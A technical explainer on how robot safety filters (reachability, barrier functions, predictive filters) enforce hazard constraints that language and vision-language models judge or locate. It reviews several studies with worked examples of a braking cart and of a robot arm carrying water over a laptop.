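# Turning language models' hazard judgments into constraints for reachability and barrier safety filters

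## Safety filters and the failure set they must be given

A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot's controller proposes and replaces any that would make a forbidden state unavoidable. Control engineers have developed such filters over the past two decades, mostly to prevent collisions. If they can model a robot's motion, they may be able to prove that it never enters the forbidden states, but someone still has to specify those states. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to get this specification from large language models and from vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text, so that a robot also avoids harms that can't be identified from the shape of its surroundings.

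Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, illustrate the problem with two tasks. In one, a robot arm carries a dry sponge over an open laptop, which is harmless. In the other, an arm carries a cup of water along the same path, and a spill would ruin the laptop. A purely geometric filter uses only the positions of the arm's joints and the outlines of solid objects, so if the cup and sponge are about the same size, it treats both tasks the same way. It allows both because the space above the laptop is empty. An engineer could forbid the arm from carrying anything through that space, but then the sponge would also have to take a longer path. Brunke and colleagues call a rule such as "no water over electronics" a semantic constraint, meaning a restriction that depends on what things are or mean as well as on where solid objects are.

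### States, margins and a braking cart

The state *s* of a robot is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the seven joint angles of the arm in Brunke and colleagues' experiments, or the position, heading and speed of a wheeled robot. The dynamics are a rule *f* that gives the next state, *f(s, u)*, from the present state and the action *u*. The nominal policy is the task controller whose actions the filter checks. It may be a planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick.

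The failure set contains the states that count as harm. Engineers usually describe it with a margin function *h(s)*, which is positive in harmless states and zero or negative in the failure set. Distance to the nearest obstacle is the common choice, but nothing restricts the margin to distances. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, a study of driver assistance in a racing simulator, put into the failure set every state in which the car has left the track or touches another car. (Some authors count a margin of exactly zero as failure and others do not; the difference matters only on the boundary.)

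A robot can have a positive margin now and still be unable to avoid failure. For example, a cart rolling towards a puddle at 1 m/s that can speed up or brake at no more than 0.5 m/s² needs at least v²/(2a) = 1 m to stop, where *v* is its speed and *a* the braking limit. If it is 0.8 m from the puddle, its margin is positive, but it will roll 0.2 m into the water even if it brakes as hard as it can. A filter therefore has to check whether the robot can still avoid failure. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to do this in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set of safe states explicitly, a control barrier function describes such a set with a formula, and a predictive filter leaves the set implicit and searches for a safe plan at each step. These methods developed separately, but Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) found in *The Safety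 Filter* that they share one modular structure.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability settles the matter in advance for every state. It computes a value function *V*, where *V(s)* is the smallest margin the robot will meet from *s* onwards if it acts as safely as possible. In discrete time, Oh and colleagues define it by a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

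V(s) = min{ h(s), maxᵤ V(f(s, u)) }

The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin from the next state on, and the robot picks the action that leads to the best next state. To solve the equation, a computer can lay a grid over the states, set *V* equal to *h* at every grid point, and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. With each pass, low values spread one step further back from the failure set.

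For the cart no grid is necessary. If *d* is the distance to the puddle, the value function is

V = d − v²/(2a)

while the cart rolls towards the water, and simply *d* when it stands still or rolls away. The Bellman equation confirms this. At 2 m from the puddle and 1 m/s the formula gives 1.00 m. After a tenth of a second of full braking it still gives 1.00; after a tenth of a second of coasting, 0.90; after a tenth of a second of full acceleration, about 0.80. The best of these is 1.00, which is smaller than the present margin of 2, so the equation returns 1.00.

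The states with a negative value form the backward reachable tube, which contains all states from which the robot can be forced into the failure set whatever it does. For the cart, the tube begins 25 cm before the puddle at 0.5 m/s, 1 m before it at 1 m/s, and 4 m before it at 2 m/s. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, distinguish the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the period under study. Safety requires the tube, because the set leaves out a cart that must roll through a narrow puddle but comes out before the period ends.

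The word "forced" refers to disturbances such as wind, slippery floors or errors in the model. Bansal and colleagues treat them as an opponent in a game. The robot steers away from the failure set, while the opponent steers towards it and may respond at every instant to the robot's choice. The game therefore covers the worst possible disturbance for whatever action the robot chooses, even though wind does not actually respond to the robot. In the Bellman equation, a minimum over disturbances goes inside the maximum over actions. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) works through a cart of this kind, with an acceleration limit of 0.5 and a disturbance that adds as much as 0.2 to its velocity. If the units are metres and seconds, a cart approaching at 1 m/s must brake as if it were approaching at 1.2 m/s, and it needs 1.44 m to stop instead of 1 m.

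The drawback of HJ reachability is that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with a hundred points per variable has ten thousand points for the cart's two variables and a trillion for a six-variable robot. Neural networks can approximate the value function instead. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) trained such a network for a simulated rocket with six state variables in about two hours on one graphics card. They then had to bound the network's error statistically, a step that an exact solution does not require.

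### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the exhaustive computation with a formula. An engineer finds a function *b* that is positive inside some set of safe states and zero on its edge, and the filter limits how fast *b* may fall. The idea has a long history. According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays inside a set exactly when *b* does not decrease at the set's edge. The modern condition applies in the interior as well, where it permits a decrease but rations it. In discrete time it reads

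b(f(s, u)) − b(s) ≥ −γ b(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

If γ is 0.1, *b* can lose at most a tenth of its value from one step to the next. A positive *b* therefore never becomes negative, so a robot that starts in the set stays in it. Control theorists call this property forward invariance.

To enforce the condition, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every step. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, it finds the one with the smallest squared distance ‖u − uₙ‖² from the nominal action uₙ. If the nominal action already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. In continuous time, for robots whose dynamics are linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

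Finding *b* is difficult. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) shows why the distance to the puddle does not work for the cart. A cart moving forward at the water's edge has a distance of zero, which still counts as safe, but it cannot brake hard enough to stay out. Subtracting the stopping distance fixes this and gives d − v²/(2a), the value function from the previous method. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses the same expression, minus a fixed safety margin, to keep moving robots apart.

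Ames and colleagues give a more general method. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, simulates it from state *s*, and sets *b(s)* to the smallest margin along the resulting trajectory. With full braking as the manoeuvre, this gives exactly the cart's formula. With gentle braking at 0.25 m/s², it gives d − 2v², so the filter treats a cart moving at 1 m/s as unsafe once d falls below 2 m. That barrier is valid but overly cautious. Most barriers for complicated robots share this problem to some degree, since they certify only some of the states that HJ reachability would find safe.

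### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a map of the safe states beforehand. At each step it simulates possible futures over a limited horizon of *H* steps and keeps a safe backup plan. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, express this as a search for the best worst-case margin:

V̂(s) = max over action sequences of minₖ h(sₖ), for k = 0, 1, …, H

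Here sₖ is the state after *k* steps. For each sequence of actions, the filter records the lowest margin along the way, and it keeps the sequence whose lowest margin is highest. If that margin is positive, the sequence is safe over the horizon, and its first action can serve as the backup. The formula is the HJ value function cut off after *H* steps and without the disturbance.

The effect of the cut-off depends on the length of the horizon. Two seconds are enough for the cart at 1 m/s because it can stop in that time, so the search gives the same number as before. With a one-second horizon, the filter can accept a state from which the cart cannot avoid the puddle. Suppose the cart is 0.9 m from the puddle and moving at 1 m/s. After a second of full braking it is 0.15 m away, so every margin inside the horizon is positive, but it is still moving at 0.5 m/s and needs another 0.25 m to stop.

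The standard remedy, which Schoellig and colleagues describe, is to accept only plans that end in a small terminal set where a simple controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For the cart, this set can be the states in which it is standing still short of the puddle. A safe plan at one step then guarantees a safe plan at the next, since the robot can always follow the rest of the old one. In this version, the filter looks for the plan whose first action is closest to the nominal action, rather than the safest plan. Feng and colleagues use no terminal set. They state that their filter has no formal guarantee of lasting safety, and rely on an indoor robot's ability to stop within a few steps.

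Predictive filters do their heavy computation while the robot moves, whereas a finished value function or barrier takes little computation to evaluate. But predictive filters adapt easily when constraints change during a task. If somebody adds a forbidden region, the filter uses the new margin function in its next search, while a value function computed for the old failure set is out of date. Feng and colleagues chose the predictive approach for this reason.

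### Switching and blending

A filter can intervene on an unsafe nominal action in two ways. A switching filter, also called least restrictive, leaves the nominal action unchanged until the value reaches zero, then replaces it with the safest available action. A blending filter corrects the nominal action earlier and by smaller amounts, as the optimization in a barrier filter does. The table compares them for a cart moving at 1 m/s whose nominal policy is to keep its speed. The filter runs ten times a second, and the blending version uses γ = 0.1.

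| Distance to puddle | Value | Switching filter | Blending filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | keep speed | keep speed |
| 2 m | 1 m | keep speed | keep speed |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | keep speed | brake at 0.25 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | brake at 0.5 m/s² | brake at 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.8 m | −0.2 m | full braking, too late | full braking, too late |

Each row shows a cart that arrives at that distance at full speed. In a continuous run, the blending filter would already have slowed the cart by the time it reached the 1.5 m distance, and the cart would creep up to the water's edge.

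Switching gives the nominal policy the most freedom but leaves no room for error. A filter that checks only the current state might find the cart 1.05 m from the puddle on one check and 0.95 m on the next, and full braking then ends 5 cm inside the puddle. Borquez and colleagues saw this effect in a rocket simulation, where the task was to reach a landing zone within a second instead of avoiding a region, so the same mathematics applies in reverse. Their switching filter left the rocket slightly outside the zone because the simulation's time steps delayed the switch. The safety controller also used only maximum thrust in one direction or the other, known as bang-bang behaviour, which made the motion jerky.

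Their blending filter limits how fast the value may change. Its parameter γ plays the same role as in the barrier condition but has no upper limit here. With a very large γ, the filter behaves much like a switching filter, and with γ near zero, it prioritizes safety and neglects the task. In the rocket example, the total cost was lowest around γ = 1. They also proved that a differentiable value function works as a barrier function for every choice of γ, so an engineer who has computed *V* can build a blending filter with little extra work.

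Oh and colleagues had 83 participants drive in the racing simulator. Those with the blending filter reported more control, comfort and satisfaction than those with a switching filter, and safety was at least as good. Blending is also preferable for a robot arm carrying a full cup, because an abrupt override can cause the spill the filter is there to prevent.

### Where the failure set comes from

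All these methods take *h* as given. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which a system will inevitably enter "a given failure set". Ames and colleagues define safety only with respect to a particular set. Brunke and colleagues observe that existing filters assume constraints already written in terms of the robot's state.

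The assumption is reasonable for walls and furniture, because a floor plan or a depth camera supplies the distances. It fails for a rug that the owner wants to keep clean, which a depth camera can hardly distinguish from bare floor. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the true failure set as the one "in the human's mind", which the set inside the filter can at best estimate.

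The estimated failure set can be too small or too large. Suppose the margin function places the near edge of the puddle 0.3 m beyond the real edge. The theorem still holds, but the cart stops 0.3 m into the water. The strip of water left out of the recorded failure set is a missed hazard. Suppose instead that the margin function marks the whole corridor as wet. The set is then over-conservative, and the filter keeps the cart from reaching the other end. In both cases the proofs cover only the recorded set, and they also depend on assumptions about the robot and its sensors.

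Turning a harm into a constraint takes three steps. Judging means deciding what is harmful, for instance that water should not pass over a laptop. Grounding means working out which region of the robot's surroundings the judgment refers to, here by finding the laptop in the camera image, measuring its position, and marking off the space above it. Enforcing means keeping the robot out of that region with any of the filters described above. This division is close to that of Feng and colleagues, who want robots to "accept, ground, and enforce" constraints in natural language, but judging is a separate step here because a robot may have to do more than accept what it is told.

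Classical controllers usually enforce the constraints. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, Du and Chan (2026) recommend using a language model as a slow supervisor that revises goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes, above a fast certified loop that runs in milliseconds. Language models are poorly suited to the fast loop because they are slow, can give different answers to the same question, and have no stability properties that a proof could use. The cart keeps moving between the supervisor's updates, which is a separate problem.

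The systems differ most in whether a person or a model judges what is unsafe. In Santos and colleagues' system, a person tells the robot to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", and a vision-language model only has to find the tape. In Brunke and colleagues' system, nobody warns the robot about the laptop. A language model receives the names of the object in the robot's hand and the objects on the table, and returns the placements it classes as unsafe. In Feng and colleagues' system, both can contribute to the judgment. A person may ask the robot to "be extra careful near stairs", and a language model then has to decide what "careful" means in metres and metres per second.

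Whether a person or a model decides what counts as a hazard affects which hazards a robot can miss. If a person decides, a hazard that nobody mentions stays outside the failure set, however good the detector is. A model can include hazards that nobody thought to mention, but the quality of the failure set then depends on how well the model judges what is harmful.

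## Reachable sets drawn around hazards that a model has located

In Santos and colleagues' system for a wheeled indoor robot, a person decides what is hazardous. The system only has to locate what a phrase such as "the area surrounded by caution tape" refers to and keep the robot out of it. Before the robot sets off, a mapping program records the walls and furniture, and a computer calculates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function for that map. A person can enlarge the failure set at any time while the robot drives.

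### From a phrase to a patch of floor

The grounding starts with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary object detector. It takes an image and any phrase and returns rectangles around the parts of the image that match, whereas conventional detectors recognize only a fixed list of categories, such as chairs and dogs. Santos and colleagues give OWLv2 the current camera image and all the commands so far, so an instruction about caution tape still applies after a later one about spilled coffee.

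The robot's camera also measures depth, meaning the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Using the depth and the camera's known optics, a program calculates where the contents of the rectangle lie in the room and projects them onto the floor plan. The resulting patch *B* joins the failure set:

new failure set = old failure set ∪ B

A rectangle around a loop of tape also contains the floor in its corners, so the patch tends to be too large. Santos and colleagues suggest that future versions outline the object pixel by pixel. A rectangle can also include free space far behind the object. To keep that space out of the patch, they discard every pixel beyond a set distance from the robot, so a large hazard enters the failure set piece by piece as the robot approaches.

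The formula adds patches to the failure set and never removes any. If OWLv2 mistakes a doormat for the rug, the doormat stays forbidden. A coffee spill also stays forbidden after somebody wipes it up. But a failure set that only grows makes it easier to update the value function correctly.

### Restarting from the old value function

Every new patch puts the value function out of date. Santos and colleagues recompute it starting from the old value function (warm-starting) rather than from the new margin function *h*, as the standard computation would.

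The cart from the previous section shows why this can save time. Suppose the cart's corridor ends in a wall, the computer already has the value function for the wall, and someone reports a puddle halfway along. For a cart that has already passed the puddle, the wall is still the main danger, so the old values there still satisfy the equation and further passes don't change them. On the near side of the puddle, the new margin is smaller than the old value, so the equation lowers the value. Later passes carry the reduction back to the states from which the cart can no longer brake in time. In a house with many rooms, a puddle in one room leaves most of the grid unchanged.

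It isn't obvious that a computation with a different starting point will reach *V\**, the correct value function for the new failure set. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) proved two results about this in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*.

- Whatever the starting function, the result is nowhere higher than *V\**. The filter may be too cautious, but it never treats a doomed state as safe.
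- If the starting function is nowhere lower than *V\**, the result is exactly *V\**, apart from numerical error.

Both proofs rely on the fact that the Bellman equation preserves order, so if one function is nowhere higher than another, the same is true after a pass. The minimum in the equation pushes the warm-started values down to *h* or below almost at once. The standard computation starts at *h*, so the warm-started values stay at or below the standard ones, which converge to *V\**. The exact result also uses the fact that a pass leaves *V\** unchanged. A function that starts at or above *V\** therefore never drops below it, and since it cannot end above *V\** either, it must converge to *V\**.

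Adding forbidden states can never raise a state's value, so the old value function is at least as high as the new one everywhere, which is the condition for the exact result. Santos and colleagues only add patches, so their warm start gives the same answer as a fresh computation, provided it runs until the values converge.

Removing a hazard instead makes the old values too low, and some may stay too low. Herbert and colleagues deliberately constructed a bad starting function from which the computation ended with the entire state space marked unsafe. In almost all their other trials, the computation still found the correct answer.

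But the exact case has a drawback. When a hazard appears, the values approach *V\** from above, so an unfinished computation still overestimates the safety of some states, and the robot has no guarantee about the new hazard until the computation ends. The filter can safely use any intermediate result when a hazard disappears, because the values then approach *V\** from below.

The time saved by a warm start varies widely. When Herbert and colleagues enlarged the failure set of a cart-like system with two state variables, the warm start took 6.0 seconds and the standard computation 6.4. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues saved more time in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019), which used a simulated three-variable robot exploring an unknown space with a camera. In one setting, a full computation took 45.7 seconds on average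 and a warm start 26.3. They cut the average to 0.6 seconds by also keeping a list of the states affected by new information, updating only those and their neighbours, and dropping each state from the list once its value stopped changing. Santos and colleagues cite both papers but describe only the warm start, not the list.

Bajcsy and colleagues also had an easier safety problem. They treated all unseen space as forbidden, so each new camera image could only shrink the forbidden region, and the old value function remained safe to use during the update. A spoken command instead forbids floor that the old value function treats as free.

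### Language and filter, separately and together

Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated homes. One had a floor mat and barbells in the corner of a living room, and the other had an expensive rug in a hallway. The commands, given at the start, were "Avoid the free weights area" and "Don't drive over the rug". The nominal policy was a planner that samples many possible movements and prefers those with low scores, where the score is the distance to the goal plus a large penalty for entering an obstacle.

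They compared four versions of the robot. Two took their obstacles only from the mapping program, and two also used the regions found by OWLv2. One version in each pair had a safety filter. The table shows whether the robot stayed out of all forbidden regions and how much of the time the filter overrode the planner.

| Obstacles from | Filter | Home gym | Filter active | Hallway | Filter active |
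|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | no | entered | – | entered | – |
| Map | yes | entered | 0% | entered | 12.37% |
| Map and language | no | collided | – | entered | – |
| Map and language | yes | stayed out | 23.83% | stayed out | 61.67% |

The mapping program could not distinguish the mat or the rug from free floor, so a filter that relied on it would not intervene there. More surprisingly, the planner also failed when it had the regions from OWLv2 but no filter. In the gym it found no way around and collided. In the hallway it slowed down and then drove over the rug. These results support using a filter, but only in comparison with one kind of planner. The planner treated obstacles as a penalty that a short route could outweigh, and it ignored disturbances, which the filter accounted for. A planner with strict constraints might have done better.

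In the hallway, the filter chose the robot's action more than half the time. The passage was probably tight already, since the filter was active 12.37% of the time even without the rug in its failure set. It was a switching filter, with a threshold slightly above zero to allow for delays. A planner that keeps steering towards a rug will trigger such a filter repeatedly. The detour also raised the robot's average cost to reach the goal, by about 15% in the gym and 20% in the hallway, compared with the planner that had only the map.

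The researchers then repeated the caution-tape task on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera. Without language or a filter, the robot drove through the taped area and reached the goal in 17.6 seconds. With language alone, it planned around the tape but hit a physical obstacle. With language and the filter, it avoided the tape and the obstacles and reached the goal in 26.2 seconds, with the filter active 29.37% of the time.

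### Vague phrases

People describe the same hazard in different ways, so Santos and colleagues varied the wording and used two measures to compare the inferred region with the true one. The area ratio is the inferred area divided by the true area. Intersection over union is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, and it equals 1 only when they match exactly.

In the home gym, the area ratio was 0.83 for "floormat and weights" and 4.04 for "exercise station", because the detector marked most of the room for the second phrase. The smaller region missed at least 17% of the true hazard, and at least three quarters of the larger region was harmless floor. The vaguer phrase therefore led to too much caution, which may block the robot's task but keeps it off the mat. This may not hold elsewhere, since the result comes from a few phrases in one scene.

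In the hallway, the ratio stayed close to 1 for "carpet", "rug", "expensive rug" and "rug in the hallway", but the intersection over union was fairly low in both homes. An inferred region that has the same area as the hazard but overlaps it poorly must leave out part of the hazard and include an equal area of harmless floor. Santos and colleagues attribute the low scores to the distance limit, which removes the far parts of a hazard. This explains the missing part but not the extra floor, which may come from the corners of the rectangles. They found that the errors had little effect on the robot's path, because the path depends mainly on what the detector finds nearby.

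The filter's mathematics does not cover these errors. Santos and colleagues recommend that future work calibrate the detector to provide some assurance about the regions it finds.

### A command that came too late

In another test in the home gym, the person gave the command "Avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds after the robot set off. Updating the value function took 3 seconds. With the filter, the robot avoided the mat when the command came early enough for the update to finish. At 12 seconds the command came too late, and the robot entered the forbidden area. The planner that had language but no filter already failed at 9 seconds, because the robot slowed down but could not turn fast enough.

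At its top speed of 1 m/s, the simulated robot could travel 3 m during an update. It could not stop and wait because its lowest speed was 0.1 m/s, though the LoCoBot could stop. If the robot enters a forbidden region, the filter still selects the action that raises the value fastest, so it steers the robot out as quickly as it can. This is useful if the region is a clean rug, but less so if it is a wet floor. Slow updates are a problem for most systems that put a large model in front of a filter, and Santos and colleagues' case is relatively mild because the value function has only three variables.

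### Checking a command forwards

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system in which nobody has to name the hazard. The system includes a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL lists the people, furniture, passable floor and possible goals in the camera image, with an outline and a confidence score for each. A central server projects the outlines onto the floor to make a map for both robots, so the car can avoid obstacles that only the other robot's camera can detect.

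A language model, Qwen3, then proposes one of five manoeuvres: proceed, avoid and proceed, replan, hold or stop. It supplies no speeds or steering angles. Conventional software turns the proposal into candidate movements and checks them before either robot receives a command.

This check uses a forward reachable tube, which starts from the robot and contains every state the robot may pass through in the next few moments if it carries out a particular command, allowing for bounded disturbances. The backward reachable tube in Santos and colleagues' system instead starts from the failure set and works back. If the forward tube does not overlap the failure set, the command is safe for that period. There is no value function to recompute when the failure set changes, because the program builds a new tube for every command.

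Mitchell's *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (2006) examined when each direction gives correct answers. If the analysis assumes the worst about every input, either direction works. If it assumes that the robot will choose its inputs well, only the backward tube is always right. For example, from 2 m away at 1 m/s, some actions take the cart into the puddle and others keep it dry. The forward tube for all its possible actions therefore touches the water, although the cart is in no danger. A forward tube for one specific command avoids this problem because only the disturbances can still vary, and the analysis assumes the worst about them.

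Dwedar and colleagues represent their tubes with zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of the form

Z = { c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

where *c* is the centre and the columns of the matrix *G*, called generators, are directions in which the true state may differ from the centre. In the plane, one generator gives a line segment and two give a parallelogram. Further generators add more sides.

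Zonotopes make the calculation fast because a step of motion needs only two simple operations. A linear map transforms the centre and each generator separately. To add an uncertainty, which is also a zonotope, the program adds the two centres and puts all the generators in one list. The robots' motion is not linear, so Dwedar and colleagues use a linear approximation near the planned path and treat the approximation error as another disturbance.

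On a line, a zonotope is an interval. Suppose the cart's position is uncertain by 5 cm either way, its command is to keep rolling at 1 m/s, and a disturbance can change its speed by up to 0.2 m/s. In each step of a tenth of a second, the centre moves forward 10 cm and the interval grows by 2 cm on each side. After 15 steps, the number that Dwedar and colleagues use, the centre has moved 1.5 m and the interval extends 35 cm on either side. If the puddle was 2 m ahead at the start, the tube ends 15 cm short of it, so the command passes the check. But the cart is now at most 85 cm from the water and needs at least 1 m to stop, so the tube has ended inside the backward reachable tube without touching the failure set.

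An earlier system by some of the same researchers closes this gap by requiring every plan to end with the robot at rest, which is also the usual remedy in predictive filters. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the nominal policy for a single robot. If the forward tube of a new plan touched an obstacle, a program tried to adjust the plan. If that failed, the robot followed the rest of its previous plan to a stop.

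The proof that this robot stays safe assumes that disturbances are bounded and that there is enough recorded motion data to cover all the robot's possible movements. It also assumes that the obstacles stand still and that the robot senses all of them at once. Hafez and colleagues reported no collisions in simulations with three or five obstacles.

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-robot system, which has to deal with moving people and an imperfect camera. Dwedar and colleagues approve a command if the robot's tube misses every enlarged obstacle, lies entirely within the floor marked as passable, and doesn't overlap the other robot's tube. The last condition compares whole tubes, so it also rejects commands that would take the two robots through the same spot at different times. None of the conditions requires the robot to be able to stop at the end of the 1.5 seconds. This problem doesn't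 appear in the motion model, because the model allows a command to change the speed instantly. That is reasonable at the average speed in the tests, 0.09 m/s, but less so at the fastest recorded speed, about 1 m/s.

### The margin around a detected person

The program enlarges each obstacle by a safety radius before it checks the tube. Dwedar and colleagues define the radius as a sum of five terms:

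r = r_robot + r_loc + r_perc + r_delay + r_margin

The terms in the radius represent the robot's size, the error in its estimated position, the perception error, the distance it may travel during processing, and a fixed reserve. A low confidence score increases the radius through the perception term. A large reprojection error, the error in placing an object from the image onto the floor, also increases the radius. If a detection has no usable score, as happened for 89 of 973 detections, the program assumes the greatest uncertainty and keeps the obstacle.

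The data are a good reason not to base the margin on confidence alone. The model detected people with an average confidence of 0.87 at an average distance of 0.91 m, but its average confidence for cabinets at about the same distance was only 0.61. A margin based only on confidence would have been narrower around people than around cabinets. Yet a model may correctly and confidently recognize a person while misjudging their position by half a metre.

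But Dwedar and colleagues do not prove that the combined radius is large enough. They describe how the perception term should respond to confidence and reprojection error but give no formula for it, and they derive no bound on how often the enlarged region contains the whole person. To support the design, they report that confidence accounts for 9.1% of the variation in a risk score and distance to the nearest obstacle for 36.8%. However, the system itself produces the risk score, and the logs they describe include no independent measurements of where people stood. These correlations suggest that confidence is a poor guide to danger, but they cannot establish that a given radius would have prevented a collision.

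The sum also has no term for the person's movement, since the delay term covers only how far the robot travels. The server accepts commands up to 1.5 seconds old in a clear scene and up to 2 seconds old when a person is moving through it, even though the scene then changes faster. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in 2 seconds. The fixed reserve could absorb some of this movement, but the researchers do not show that it does.

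### What the two-robot tests measured

Dwedar and colleagues recorded 1,953 decisions over 65 seconds in four indoor scenes. The program approved motion in 39.8% of them.

| Scene | Decisions | Motion approved |
|---|---|---|
| Office, approach to a goal | 720 | 56.4% |
| Stairwell | 361 | 0% |
| Corridor, a pedestrian enters | 421 | 47.7% |
| A person close by throughout | 451 | 37.9% |

In the stairwell, the most informative scene, the obstacle condition held in all 361 decisions because a staircase going down is empty space. The program still rejected every movement because the stairs lay outside the floor marked as passable. Marking the passable floor excluded a hazard that a list of dangerous objects would have missed, and no one had to name it.

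The other percentages are harder to interpret because the researchers do not report which decisions were correct. A refusal may have prevented a collision or delayed a harmless movement. In the scene with a person close by, the system classed its own state as unsafe 68.5% of the time but approved motion 37.9% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least 6.4% of the decisions it approved motion while classing the state as unsafe. Dwedar and colleagues explain that the "avoid and proceed" command is for cases where an obstacle is near but a clear path remains. Whether those paths were clear depends on the unproven radius.

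The number of decisions also overstates the amount of evidence. The system logged 30 decisions a second, but the researchers estimate that a full cycle with both language models takes about 1.2 seconds, so most decisions must have reused an older description of the scene. The issued command changed only 31 times in the whole recording.

None of the four scenes was designed to test the condition that keeps the robots apart. Dwedar and colleagues planned comparisons that would remove the reachability check, remove the vision-language model or vary the safety radius, but left them for future work. Santos and colleagues' smaller experiment is more informative about the effect of removing components, because it included versions without the filter and without language.

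## A robot arm that asks a language model which placements are dangerous

Brunke and colleagues use a language model to judge what is dangerous for a Franka FR3, a robot arm with seven joints, to do. A remote operator or an automatic policy steers the arm's hand, and the filter checks every command against both ordinary collision constraints and constraints from the language model. The example of the cup of water and the laptop shows how the system uses a camera image to correct the arm's movement.

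### From images to names

Before the task starts, a depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene from different positions. A segmentation model, Segment Anything, outlines the objects in each image. A second model, CLIP, then converts each outlined region into a list of numbers that can be compared with its lists for words and other pictures. A program merges outlines from different images if they lie in the same place and have similar lists, producing a three-dimensional cloud of measured points for each object.

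Brunke and colleagues then name each object by choosing the category from ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, whose CLIP embedding is closest to the object's own. The language model later receives these names instead of the images, so if the program labels a laptop a tray, the model is asked whether water is dangerous above a tray. The names also leave out an object's condition, since a hot stove and a cold one are both a "stove". The prompt does include a short description of the scene, written by the user or generated by a VLM from a few images, which could supply some of this information.

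### One question per pair

The language model, GPT-4o, receives the scene description, the name of the held object, the name of one other object and several worked examples. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are:

- unsafe spatial relationships: {(laptop, above)}
- unsafe behaviour: {(laptop, caution)}
- orientation of the hand: {constrained rotation}

The system covers twelve spatial relationships, including "above", "under" and "around". For the robot experiments, Brunke and colleagues asked the language model about each combination of object and relationship separately, repeated each question and took the majority answer. They also asked whether the arm should be cautious near each object and whether it could rotate what it held. With 16 other objects on a table, the twelve relationships alone require 192 questions before any repetition. This takes time, but the scene doesn't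 change, so the questions can be asked before the arm moves.

Majority voting removes only some errors. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. But if the model is wrong 80% of the time because it misunderstands the hazard, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

Brunke and colleagues tested the questions on a dataset of more than 50 constraints they had labelled themselves, including objects and scenes absent from the robot experiments. They compared asking for all the constraints in one prompt with asking for them one at a time. Precision is the share of the model's constraints that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct constraints that the model found. The last three columns convert these scores into numbers per 100 correct constraints.

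| Method | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 29% | 78% | 78 | 22 | 191 |
| One prompt per constraint | 60% | 99% | 99 | 1 | 66 |

Separate prompts reduced both kinds of error, and the drop in missed hazards from 22 to 1 matters most for safety. But the scores may be too favourable, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the final prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on the validation data. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, and newer models may judge hazards better or worse.

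The model misses almost no hazards, and its precision is only 60% partly because it is asked so many questions. Suppose only 5 of the 192 pairs on the crowded table are dangerous, and the model flags all five along with 2% of the harmless pairs. That gives nearly four false alarms and five real hazards, so the precision is about 57%, even though the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. To improve precision much further, the model would have to be almost perfect on harmless pairs.

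### A column above the laptop

The program then converts the pair (laptop, above) into a region of space. It copies the laptop's point cloud, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits one smooth shape around both clouds. This shape is a column that rises from the laptop to a height the hand can't reach.

The shape is a superquadric, a family of surfaces that includes ellipsoids, cylinders and boxes with rounded edges. In coordinates centred on the shape, its formula is

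g(x, y, z) = ( (x/aₓ)^(2/ε₂) + (y/a_y)^(2/ε₂) )^(ε₂/ε₁) + (z/a_z)^(2/ε₁)

where the three *a* values set its size along each axis and the two ε values set how box-like it is, with absolute values taken for *x*, *y* and *z*. If both ε values are 1, the shape is an ellipsoid, and as they approach 0 it becomes a box. The function *g* is below 1 inside the shape, exactly 1 on its surface and above 1 outside. The margin function is therefore

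h = g − 1

which is positive as long as the hand is outside the column. One superquadric can't follow a hollow or bent object closely, so Brunke and colleagues fit separate ones to parts such as the laptop's keyboard and screen.

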